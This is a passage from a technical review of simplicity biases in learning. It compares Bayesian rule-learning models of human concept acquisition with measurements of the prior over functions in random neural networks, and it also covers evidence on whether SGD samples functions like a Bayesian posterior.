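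With b = 3, the model also reproduces the order of difficulty of the six types, with error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%. The rates for types III, IV and V are close to the 25% a learner would get by following the rule "black", which classifies six of the eight objects correctly. No one-feature rule beats chance on type II or type VI. Difficulty in this model therefore depends on both the length of the exact rule and the accuracy of shorter rules, which helps explain why type III can be harder than type II even though their formulas are equally long. With b = 1, the model instead predicts that type II is harder than types III to V. Other researchers have observed this reversal in rhesus monkeys, and in people when the features are hard to perceive separately, although Goodman and colleagues say the match may be accidental.

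### Choosing a rule from a few examples

Goodman and colleagues ran the closest test of which concept people acquire. Their amoebas varied in seven binary features, giving 128 possible objects, the same space in which Mingard and colleagues studied networks. They showed 47 students a few amoebas chosen at random, three to six members of a species and two non-members, and then asked the students to classify all 128. A prior matters far more here than in Feldman's task, because at least 120 of the objects were new.

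Goodman and colleagues first fixed the model's two parameters, b and a rate of careless answers, without fitting them to the responses. Encoding one participant's 128 answers with the model's predictions would then take about 78 bits on average, compared with 128 bits for guessing. The model beat chance on 85% of the 140 runs. When the researchers fitted the parameters to each run, the best rule for a participant's answers usually involved only one or two features.

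Predicting which short rule an individual will use is harder. In one run, "feature 1 is 1" fitted all five examples but matched only 50% of the participant's later answers. "Feature 5 is 0" was wrong about one example but matched 97% of those answers. The participant had apparently picked the rule that fitted the examples less well, though both were equally simple. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person holds one rule or a few, drawn at random from the posterior. On this account, the prior can predict how many people will settle on a rule, but not which people.

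### Which logical words people use

The length of a rule depends on the words available for writing it. With only "and", "or" and "not", the type II rule takes four literals. If "if and only if" is also a basic word, the rule becomes "black if and only if triangular", which is as short as "black and triangular". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence to compare possible sets of basic words, or primitives, by how well each predicted human learning.

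Piantadosi and colleagues recruited 1,596 people online to learn the invented word "wudsy", which stood for one of 108 concepts, from "blue" to "same shape as one of the largest blue objects". Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, judged which shapes were wudsy, and saw the correct answers after each set. The researchers prepared two sequences of sets for each concept. They fitted the models' parameters to people's answers on one sequence and tested the predictions on the other.

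The table shows some of the results for concepts that need only Boolean logic. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better.

| Model | Log-likelihood on new sequences | Variance explained in responses | Variance explained in concept difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| Alternatives made of conditions, as in Rational Rules | −16,344 | 89% | 66% |
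| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| "Not both" only | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
| The first set of words, without a preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |
| Stored examples | −23,634 | 55% | 15% |

"Not both" can express every Boolean concept by itself, but even "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". People's learning doesn't follow the lengths of concepts in this language. Among richer languages, the four best sets of primitives were statistically indistinguishable, and the best was not significantly better than plain "and", "or" and "not". For concepts about relations between objects, the best account added "there exists" and "for all" applied to objects, but not to properties or sets.

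Removing the preference for short rules worsened the model's predictions much more than changing the vocabulary did. Without that preference, the model still explained 77% of the variance in responses, because the examples rule out many hypotheses, but it could barely predict which concepts were hard. This is stronger evidence for a simplicity bias than a close fit to old data, since the models had to predict answers to new sequences of examples.

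However, the learner in these models is not an ideal Bayesian. The fitted versions treat nearly half of the labels as noise and give an example seen ten steps ago about a tenth of the weight of a recent one. The evidence supports a bias towards short rules in learners who also forget and make mistakes.

### Stored examples and prototypes

Many psychologists doubt that people learn concepts as rules. In prototype theories, a learner stores a typical or average member of the category and compares new items with it. In exemplar theories, the learner stores the examples themselves and judges a new item by its similarity to them. Feldman's review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, describes most concept-learning theories of its time as exemplar theories.

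Both theories arose from real problems with rules. People struggle to define everyday words, and they regard some members of a category as better examples than others, whereas a rule treats all members alike. In Medin and Schaffer's task, most members of the category differ from 0000 in just one feature. Participants in a later replication never saw 0000 during training, but they put it in the category 82% of the time, more often than any other new object.

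Averaging over rules produces the same effect. The most probable rules for this category all accept 0000 but differ on many other objects. Averaging also explains a result that prototype models do not. People accepted 0101 more often than 0010 or 1000, although it differs from 0000 in two features and the others differ in only one. Researchers had taken this as evidence that people store exemplars. Rational Rules predicts it because the two best short rules, "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 3 is 0", both accept 0101, while 0010 and 1000 each fail one of them.

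Prototype theories also predict that people will learn a category more easily if a weighted sum of the features can separate members from non-members. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981 with closely matched categories and found that the separable ones could be harder to learn. Rational Rules predicts this result for the pair that Goodman and colleagues examined, because the non-separable category has more accurate rules of moderate length.

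Exemplar theories are harder to rule out. On Medin and Schaffer's category, an exemplar model explains 96% of the variance in people's average judgments, compared with 98% for Rational Rules. The rule model uses one fitted parameter instead of at least four, but the difference in fit is too small to be strong evidence for either theory. Individual answers are more informative than averages. Participants in Piantadosi and colleagues' experiment often made mistakes up to some point and then answered almost perfectly, as if they had found the rule. Because this improvement came at different times for different people, the average looked like gradual learning.

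The exemplar model's poor result in the table above is also evidence that storing examples doesn't fully explain how people do this task. Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs found a similar gap in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*. Their model, which generates small programs to describe visual concepts, matched people's generalisations significantly better than two exemplar models did, including one that computed similarity using features from a deep image network. But the experimenters in the wudsy study defined every category by a rule, which favours learners who look for one. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that many everyday concepts, especially natural kinds such as animals, may work differently.

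### Rules and similarity in natural images

Some concepts may be better captured by rules and others by similarity. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization*, tested this idea with networks trained to classify photographs and other images. They measured a concept's "subjective complexity" as the smallest number of learned attributes the network needed to tell it apart from other concepts. This number was low for toy bricks, rose for image sets of intermediate visual complexity, peaking with animal photographs, and fell again for ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. They explain the fall by suggesting that a very complex concept can have one distinctive attribute, such as a dog-like face, that makes a long description unnecessary.

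Shi and colleagues then compared the networks' internal representations with human rankings. They tested similarity by asking which known concepts were closest to a new one, and rules by using analogies of the form "cucumber is to banana as watermelon is to what?" Representations with higher subjective complexity did better on the analogies (r = 0.68) and worse on similarity (r = −0.48). The network trained on ImageNet did best on similarity, and one trained on simple objects with combined attributes did best on the analogies.

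These correlations suggest that rules help most when a concept depends on several separable attributes, and that similarity helps most when one overall impression is enough. But the representations were trained on only four datasets, and completing an analogy is only a rough proxy for applying a logical rule. Shi and colleagues also measured what the networks had learned and used people only to supply the correct rankings, so the study did not test whether human learners switch between rules and similarity in the same way.

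## The preference for simple functions in untrained networks

The grammar in Rational Rules is a guess about the prior that people bring to a task, and psychologists can test it only through people's answers. A neural network's prior is easier to measure, because its random starting weights determine a function before it has seen any data. The prior over functions, P(f), is the fraction of random weight draws that produce f. If this fraction were the same for every function, any preference for simple concepts would have to come from training.

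### Measuring the prior by drawing random weights

To estimate P(f), researchers draw weights many times, run each network on every possible input and record its truth table, the list of its answers in a fixed order. The frequency of each table is the estimate of its probability. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), using the same seven yes-or-no features that Mingard and colleagues later used. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They checked that this network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions.

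If all these functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same table twice. In fact, some tables came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probabilities closely followed a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable parameters:

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

By this formula, the most common function appears in about one draw in 89, and the thousandth most common in about one in 89,000. The curve was nearly the same whether the weights came from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, across several different spreads.

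The sample covers only the most probable functions. If the formula holds for every function, P(f) varies over about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show at most ten of them, and the rest of the range is an extrapolation. A function that appears once in 10^8 draws gets an estimated probability of 10^−8 even if its true probability is far lower, so the researchers left such points out of their plots of probability against complexity. The formula implies that about five in six draws land on functions too rare for a sample of 10^8 to measure.

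### Scoring truth tables by compression

The frequencies alone don't show that the common functions are simple. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, both Oxford studies used a substitute based on the compression method that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. The method reads the truth table from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A repetitive table needs few words. For a table of n entries, the complexity is:

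K(f) = log2 n × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

With 128 entries, each word counts for 7 bits. The two constant tables, all 0s and all 1s, get 7 bits by definition.

Suppose the table lists the inputs in ascending binary order. The rule "the last feature is present" gives 010101…, which splits into three words (0, then 1, then a remainder that only repeats) and scores 21 bits. The rule "the third feature is present" gives alternating blocks of sixteen 0s and sixteen 1s, which split into four words and score 28 bits. The two rules are equally simple, so the 7-bit difference comes entirely from the order of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter but consider the effect negligible for simple orderings like this one. The measure also gives scores that are too high for complex tables. Mingard and colleagues found random tables scoring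 up to 179 bits, although 128 bits are enough to write down any table in full, so the scores are better read as a ranking than as true lengths.

In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other measures gave similar results, including the share of inputs whose label flips when one feature changes and the size of a shortened Boolean formula, which is close to Feldman's measure for people. The balance between yes and no answers is a cruder measure. By that measure, 010101… is no simpler than a table filled in by coin tosses, since about half the answers are yes in both, but random networks produce 010101… much more often than the average balanced table.

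Image networks have too many possible inputs to list a whole truth table, so Valle Pérez and colleagues looked only at how a four-layer convolutional network labels 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They drew 250 sets of weights and measured the complexity of each labelling by its critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. More probable labellings had lower ratios. This is weaker evidence than the Boolean counts, because the probabilities came from an approximation for very wide networks.

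### A bound from algorithmic information theory

The theory behind these experiments predicts an upper limit on how often a complex function can turn up:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's architecture and the complexity measure but not on f. The formula builds on the coding theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If a universal computer runs random programs, the probability that it outputs x equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so simpler outputs are more likely. Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived this weaker bound in 2018 for a much wider class of processes that turn random inputs into outputs. It has also worked well for processes as different as RNA folding and a model of option prices. In a neural network of fixed size, which is not a universal computer, the weights are the input and the function is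 the output.

Common functions cannot be complex, because an efficient code can give them short names. Such a code gives an outcome of probability P a name of about −log2 P bits, so a function that turns up once in a thousand draws of the weights gets a name of about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can work out the probabilities of all the functions and decode the name. The function's full description is therefore about 10 bits plus a fixed number of bits to describe the architecture and the distribution. The resulting bound on complexity is informative only if that fixed number is small compared with the complexity of a typical function. The bound also requires that many weight settings give the same function, that the map from weights to functions is nonlinear, and that its outputs are not mainly pseudorandom. Pseudorandom outputs, such as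 the digits of π, compress poorly even though a short program can generate them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all these conditions, though they call the one about pseudorandom outputs the least understood.

As Valle Pérez and colleagues note, the bound does not prove that networks prefer simple functions, only that any bias will take the form it describes. A network that gave every table the same probability, 2^−128, would also satisfy the bound with suitable constants. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

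The bound is only an upper limit, so a function can be both simple and rare. Mingard and colleagues found examples among functions of five features, whose tables have 32 entries. The table 0011 repeated eight times is the rule "the fourth feature is present", and 1001 repeated eight times is the rule "the fourth and fifth features match". Both split into four Lempel–Ziv words, so the measure gives them the same complexity. Yet the second table did not appear once in 10^8 draws, and networks trained on 16 of its 32 entries predicted the others rather poorly. Trained networks did even worse on parity, which depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Their predictions on the unseen inputs were worse than chance, although a very short program computes parity.

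The matching rule has the same form as Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's type II category, which people find the second easiest, and parity over three features is their type VI, the hardest. So parity is hard for both networks and people, but the matching rule seems harder for networks than its short description would suggest. Piantadosi and colleagues' point about logical words applies here too, since a rule that is short in one language need not be short in the one a learner effectively uses. Such simple but rare functions have a small total probability because most weight settings are complex and these functions come from unusually simple ones. With more data the difficulty can disappear. On seven features, networks trained on 100 of the 128 labels generalised well on both rules.

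### Why the strength of the preference matters

An untrained network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one and still compute a complex function almost every time, because there are so many more complex functions. With an ideal measure of complexity, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so about 2^K functions have complexity K. If P(f) halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues write this total as P(K), the chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K. Zipf's law implies the same even spread, since each doubling of the rank, from r to 2r, adds 1/128 to the total probability, whatever the value of r.

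A simplified calculation shows what happens when the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose that 2^(K−1) functions have complexity K, for K from 1 to 128, and that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK). The network is given 64 labels from a target function with a complexity of 40 bits. Each function unrelated to the target fits all 64 labels with probability 2^−64.

| Value of a | Prior probability of the ten most complex levels | Odds of the target against all unrelated functions that fit |
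|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 262,000 to 1 in favour |
| 0.8 | 75% | 22 to 1 in favour |
| 0.7 | 88% | 14 to 1 against |
| 0 (all functions equal) | 99.9% | 2 × 10^19 to 1 against |

With a = 0.7, the prior still makes the target 2^28 (about 270 million) times as probable as an 80-bit function. But the complex functions that fit the data are more probable in total, because they outnumber the target by a much larger factor. The calculation leaves out functions that differ from the target in only a few entries, and real networks often learn one of these, so the odds are a rough guide to the size of the effect.

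The 2018 study could not test this argument, because ReLU networks have nearly the same prior whatever the spread of their weights. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh units, which map their summed input to a value between −1 and 1. They varied the spread of the random weights, σ, from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network, drawing the weights 10^8 times at each setting. At σ = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, and P(K) was nearly flat. At σ = 8, P(K) rose steeply with complexity.

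Even at σ = 8, the network has a strong preference for simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, which corresponds to a ≈ 2/3 in the simplified calculation. This figure is also an extrapolation. No function appeared more than once in 10^8 draws at that setting, so the researchers extended the trend in P(K) down to complexities that the sample never reached.

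The errors of the trained networks fit this argument. The narrow-spread network's advantage on simple targets shrank as the targets became more complex, and neither network did well on very complex ones. But the spread also determines where training starts, so these results support an explanation based on the prior only if training picks functions roughly in proportion to P(f).

Mingard and colleagues also tried replacing the gradual preference with a hard limit, discarding every function above a chosen complexity cap. They used 100 training labels, which left 28 unknown entries and 2^28 possible functions, few enough to check one by one. An unbiased learner picked at random from the remaining functions. For the networks, they trained 5,000 copies until they fitted all the labels, then discarded those that had learned a function above the cap.

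When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the labels. All of them did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to it, while the error of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed because that network seldom found complex functions, even when they were allowed. In 10,000 training runs on one target, the network with σ = 1 found no solution with complexity much above 70 bits, and the one with σ = 8 found none much below 70.

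The cap helps the unbiased learner because it leaves fewer functions to choose from. Another restriction could do the same without favouring simplicity. If the learner knew that exactly 32 of the 128 answers were yes, it could discard all but about one function in 200 million, and many of those left would look random. The advantage of a simplicity bias over other restrictions therefore depends on whether the targets are simple. A cap requires the learner to know roughly how complex the target is, whereas a flat P(K) gives a reasonable chance to any target the labels can identify, whatever its complexity.

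### Ordered and chaotic networks

The spread of the weights changes the prior because it affects whether the signals from two different inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the layers. A deep tanh network with a small spread and relatively large bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum) is in the ordered regime, where the two signals become more alike with each layer. At the extreme of this regime, the network gives the same answer to every input, so it can compute only the two constant functions. With a large spread, the network is in the chaotic regime, where the signals from even similar inputs drift apart from layer to layer until they are nearly unrelated. Changing a single feature can then easily change the answer.

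Mingard and colleagues show that as the width, the number of layers and the spread of the weights all go to infinity, the network's outputs for different inputs become independent. Each output is then equally likely to take either value, so every function on m inputs has the same probability, 2^−m. The preference for simplicity has disappeared, although the architecture can express the same functions as before. The ten-layer network with σ = 8 lies between this limit and the ordered regime. There is no formula yet for how quickly the preference fades between the two.

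Depth has opposite effects in the two kinds of network. In tanh networks with a large spread, more layers push the network further into chaos and weaken the preference. ReLU networks have no such chaotic regime. In the 2018 experiments, going from no hidden layers to two let the network compute more complex functions, but going to five and eight shifted the distribution back towards simple ones. Earlier proofs that Mingard and colleagues describe are consistent with this. In a network with no hidden layers and no bias term, every possible number of yes answers is equally likely. Because so few tables are very lopsided, this makes them far more common than they would be if tables were chosen at random. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, the tendency towards lopsided tables gets stronger with each layer.

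The activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies) therefore determines whether changing the spread of the weights can destroy the preference for simple functions. Engineers do not normally use the chaotic settings in these experiments, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often practical networks lose this preference.

The same pattern appears with images. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger spreads and more layers both increased the error on new images. In such networks with random weights, a larger spread also made labellings with a high critical sample ratio much more common. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the simplicity-biased network lost much of its advantage.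 They could not calculate the likelihoods for these larger problems, so the Bayesian explanation here depends on the resemblance to the Boolean case. They also found no settings that made the preference for simple functions much stronger than in the standard network, so nobody has tested whether networks with a considerably steeper prior would do better or worse.

### Small weights as a second source of simplicity

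A preference for simple functions can also come from the size of the weights. Engineers commonly train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights end up large only where they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinkage. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. If complex functions need larger norms, weight decay penalises complexity even though it acts on each weight separately.

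Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection of this kind for looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and have a memory that grows as they run. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. As K(f) goes to infinity, the smallest norm of any such network that computes f satisfies:

(smallest norm)^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

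The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The exponent p sets the norm, with p = 2 for the sum of squares. If every nonzero weight equals δ or −δ, the left side is the number of nonzero weights.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N nonzero weights can be written as a program that lists the positions and values of those weights. Each position takes about log2 N bits, so the program needs about N × log2 N bits. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large, mostly empty weight matrix, and the rest of the network reads the pattern and runs the program. Each nonzero weight again carries about log2 N bits, because it could have been in many different positions. The bit counts for the two translations match so closely that their ratio tends to 1.

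The agreement holds only for extremely long programs. Even for a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the construction in the proof needs about 375,000 for the matrix alone. For a table of 128 bits, the construction would use a matrix with nine entries, which cannot hold the information. The theorem therefore gives no definite result for the seven-feature functions for which researchers have measured P(f).

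Musat then shows that the best possible result of training with weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code. This holds only if training reaches the global optimum and the strength of the decay matches the length of that code, which nobody knows in advance. Even then, the theorem compares only total code lengths, so two learners could both compress almost perfectly in this sense and still acquire different rules. For example, totals of 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 bits differ by only 0.1%, but under a prior of 2^(−K) the hypothesis with the shorter total is 2^1000 times as probable as the other.

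Other results cover networks without loops. Musat cites a 2025 proof by Mingard and co-authors for two-layer networks whose weights can take only three values. The proof links the network's complexity to the length of a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, the form that rules take in the Rational Rules model. In that narrow setting, keeping the network simple favours the same kind of short rule that people favour according to that model. Musat also cites Jacot (2025), who relates the smallest norm of a residual network (one whose layers add their output to their input) to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function.

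It is not yet known whether small weights also explain the pattern in P(f). Musat tried to extend the theorem to random looped networks, with partly negative results. He drew each weight independently from the same distribution and let the networks grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. He leaves open whether the first kind of distribution could still give a sensible prior over programs. For now, the theorem about the smallest norm and the measurements of random networks are separate evidence about different kinds of network.

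The norm of a trained network can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings and three random starts for each. They compared several measures with the generalisation gap, which is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. Networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if a small norm indicated a simple function that generalises well. Effective degree, which measures how sharply the network's output bends along a line between two images, predicted the gap much better.

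This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the smallest norm among all networks that compute a function. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias terms of one layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the function unchanged but can greatly increase the norm. A trained network's norm therefore gives at most an upper limit on the complexity of what it has learned, and the limit may be very loose.

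## Whether training picks functions as a Bayesian would

The measurements of P(f) describe networks with random weights, but engineers train networks with SGD instead of drawing random weights until one set fits the data. The prior can therefore predict what a network learns only if SGD ends at each function about as often as such random drawing would.

### The claim

Let S be the training set. Suppose someone draws random weights many times, discards every network that gets any label in S wrong, and records the functions that the remaining networks compute. The share of these networks that compute f is the Bayesian posterior:

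P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the marginal likelihood, which here is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Now suppose the same person starts from random weights, trains with SGD until the network fits S, records the function, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that end at f is P_SGD(f | S). The claim is that the two shares are roughly equal:

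P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S)

For example, suppose only three functions fit S, and random networks compute them with probabilities 10^−6, 10^−8 and 10^−8. Their posterior probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%, so about 98 in 100 training runs should end at the first function. If training matches the posterior in general, SGD is just a fast way of finding networks that fit, and the inductive bias comes from the prior.

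Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling on a Boolean target with a complexity of 84 bits. Two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as Bayesian sampling did, although they saw possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether the two agree on images and text.

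### Counting the functions that networks learn

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions. To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network from a million random starts, stopped each run as soon as the network made no training errors, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared.

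Random drawing would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. Given the training labels, a standard formula gives the distribution of the test outputs. The researchers drew a million sets of test labels from this distribution without training any network. The calculation does not use the correct test labels, so it is a real prediction of what training will produce.

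The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 99.96% of the Bayesian probability and 97.7% of the SGD probability. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in each sample. The two estimates for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small when the average function that fits has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD.

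The number of functions with matching probabilities makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for single images gives a good estimate of a whole function's probability. The probabilities for 100 images therefore roughly determine the probabilities of all 2^100 functions, and a few hard images account for most of the errors. Much of the agreement arises because training and Bayesian inference tend to misclassify the same images, at similar rates.

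The two probabilities were also correlated for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for convolutional and recurrent networks. They matched less closely with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because the Gaussian process then needed a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. For the digits, they matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

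One of these experiments added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network. This lowered the network's error on the clothing photographs from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also made the best function found, which gets one test image wrong, more probable under both methods. The posterior therefore correctly indicated how this change would affect the result of training.

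The agreement was much weaker when the researchers replaced 20% of the digit labels with random ones. On 50 test images, the functions found in both samples still had 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability for trained networks. About three quarters of the training runs thus ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. The trained networks also had a higher test error, 13.4% compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian sample.

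### Why training might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues explain both the agreement and the failure by comparing two regions of weight space. The first contains all the weights that compute f, and its volume, weighted by the distribution of the random weights, determines P_B. The second is f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which SGD ends at f, and its volume determines P_SGD. The two volumes can differ, but if the first varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, a function with a vastly larger region will probably also have a larger basin, whatever else affects training. Random labels make the posterior much less uneven, so other influences on training matter more.

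This argument is informal and limits the claim to cases where the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit. A more formal argument compares SGD with gradient descent with random noise added at every step. With the right amount of noise, this noisy descent eventually samples weights from the posterior. Smith and Le (2017) show in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that it then ends up near a particular minimum of the loss with a probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is the posterior added up over the surrounding valley. However, the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, and reaching the long-run distribution could take far longer than any real training run. In most of the 2020 experiments, training stopped at the first perfect fit.

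### A calculated posterior over complexity

The later Boolean study by Mingard and colleagues tested whether the prior and the data combine as Bayes' rule says. If f gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε(f) of all inputs, the probability that it fits m randomly chosen examples is (1 − ε(f))^m. With 128 inputs and m = 64, this is about 60% for a function with one wrong entry, 0.5% for one with ten, and 2^−64 for one with half its entries wrong. (The formula treats the examples as independent draws. If all 64 are different, the exact probability for one wrong entry is 50%.)

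There are too many functions to do this for each one, so the researchers grouped them by Lempel–Ziv complexity K:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of complexity K with the smallest error

They had already measured P(K) by drawing random weights. For three target functions and several training-set sizes, they compared the calculated distribution with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned. They did this for the σ = 1 network and the σ = 8 network, which is less biased toward simple functions. The calculation reproduced the main trends in every case, and the results changed little when they used the closest one or fifty functions instead of the closest five.

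The calculation uses the target function, so someone who had only the training labels could not have done it. Computing ε(f) requires the correct answer for every input. The researchers also looked for low-error functions by changing up to five of the target's entries, and they sampled further functions. The prior, however, came from untrained networks, and the researchers did not adjust it to match the trained ones.

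Small training sets test the prior better than large ones, because the two networks should then learn functions of different complexity. As m grows, the likelihood concentrates near the complexity of the target, so even quite different priors would give similar answers. Since many functions have the same complexity, the calculation can give the correct distribution over K without identifying the function a network learned. A separate Gaussian-process calculation for a similar Boolean task, which needs only the training labels, also closely matched the results of SGD.

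The journal published the referees' reports and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee asked twice for a statistical test of the match between the calculated and observed distributions, and the authors eventually added several tests to the supplement. Another objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven yes-or-no features, and that the results therefore have little bearing on real networks. The authors compared their set-up to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. They also added an experiment with 128 features. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger random weights did not generalise at all. This extends the link between the prior and generalisation to a larger problem, but the experiment could not repeat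 the full seven-feature calculation because 2^128 possible inputs are too many to list. The referee who had raised the objection still opposed publication, while two others supported it.

### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise because weights that do well on new data take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. If P_SGD ≈ P_B, a network with weights sampled at random from those that fit the training data should typically do about as well on new data as a trained one. Similar accuracy would not show that P_SGD ≈ P_B, because two methods can be equally accurate and still prefer different functions.

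The most direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training set S. This takes 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the probability that a single draw fits, and it quickly becomes impractical as S grows. If every labelling were equally likely, fitting 32 yes-or-no labels would take about 4 billion draws. A preference for simple functions reduces this number when the target is simple, but each extra example can still raise it.

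*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests with opposite results. In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the networks fitted up to 32 examples from two classes, and these networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. In 2026, Yang and co-authors used a method from molecular simulation on much larger training sets. In many of their models, most of the weight settings that fitted well generalised about as well as SGD or better, although in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

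Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to two values so that the number of possible settings was finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time, favoring changes that lead to combinations with low estimates, and raises a combination's estimate each time it visits. As the estimates for common combinations rise, the algorithm moves to them less readily, until it visits all combinations about equally often. The estimates then show the relative number of settings for each combination.

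The table shows results for the base network on ten-class versions of the digit and clothing datasets. The "random weights" column gives the most common test accuracy among the weight settings that fit every training example. The number of settings falls off steeply on both sides of this value, so a randomly drawn one would almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training examples at every step.

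| Dataset | Training examples | Random weights | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across the three networks that Pakman and colleagues tested, SGD's advantage was 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 examples and 7 to 12 points with 600. They conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. They suggest that this reconciles the two earlier results.

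The trend is less clear than this conclusion implies. All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples, but four widened between 300 and 600. Some training results also varied by 5 points or more from run to run, so small changes in the gap may be noise. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. On MNIST, the base network with random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

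Even with 600 examples, training did better than random weights in every comparison. The 2020 study found close agreement with 10,000 examples, which fits the idea that the difference shrinks with more data. But that study used ordinary weights, two classes and a Gaussian process. Nobody has yet tested one kind of network across dataset sizes, from those where the two methods clearly differ to those where they agree. Computing time is a serious obstacle, since the longest of Pakman and colleagues' runs took 645 hours.

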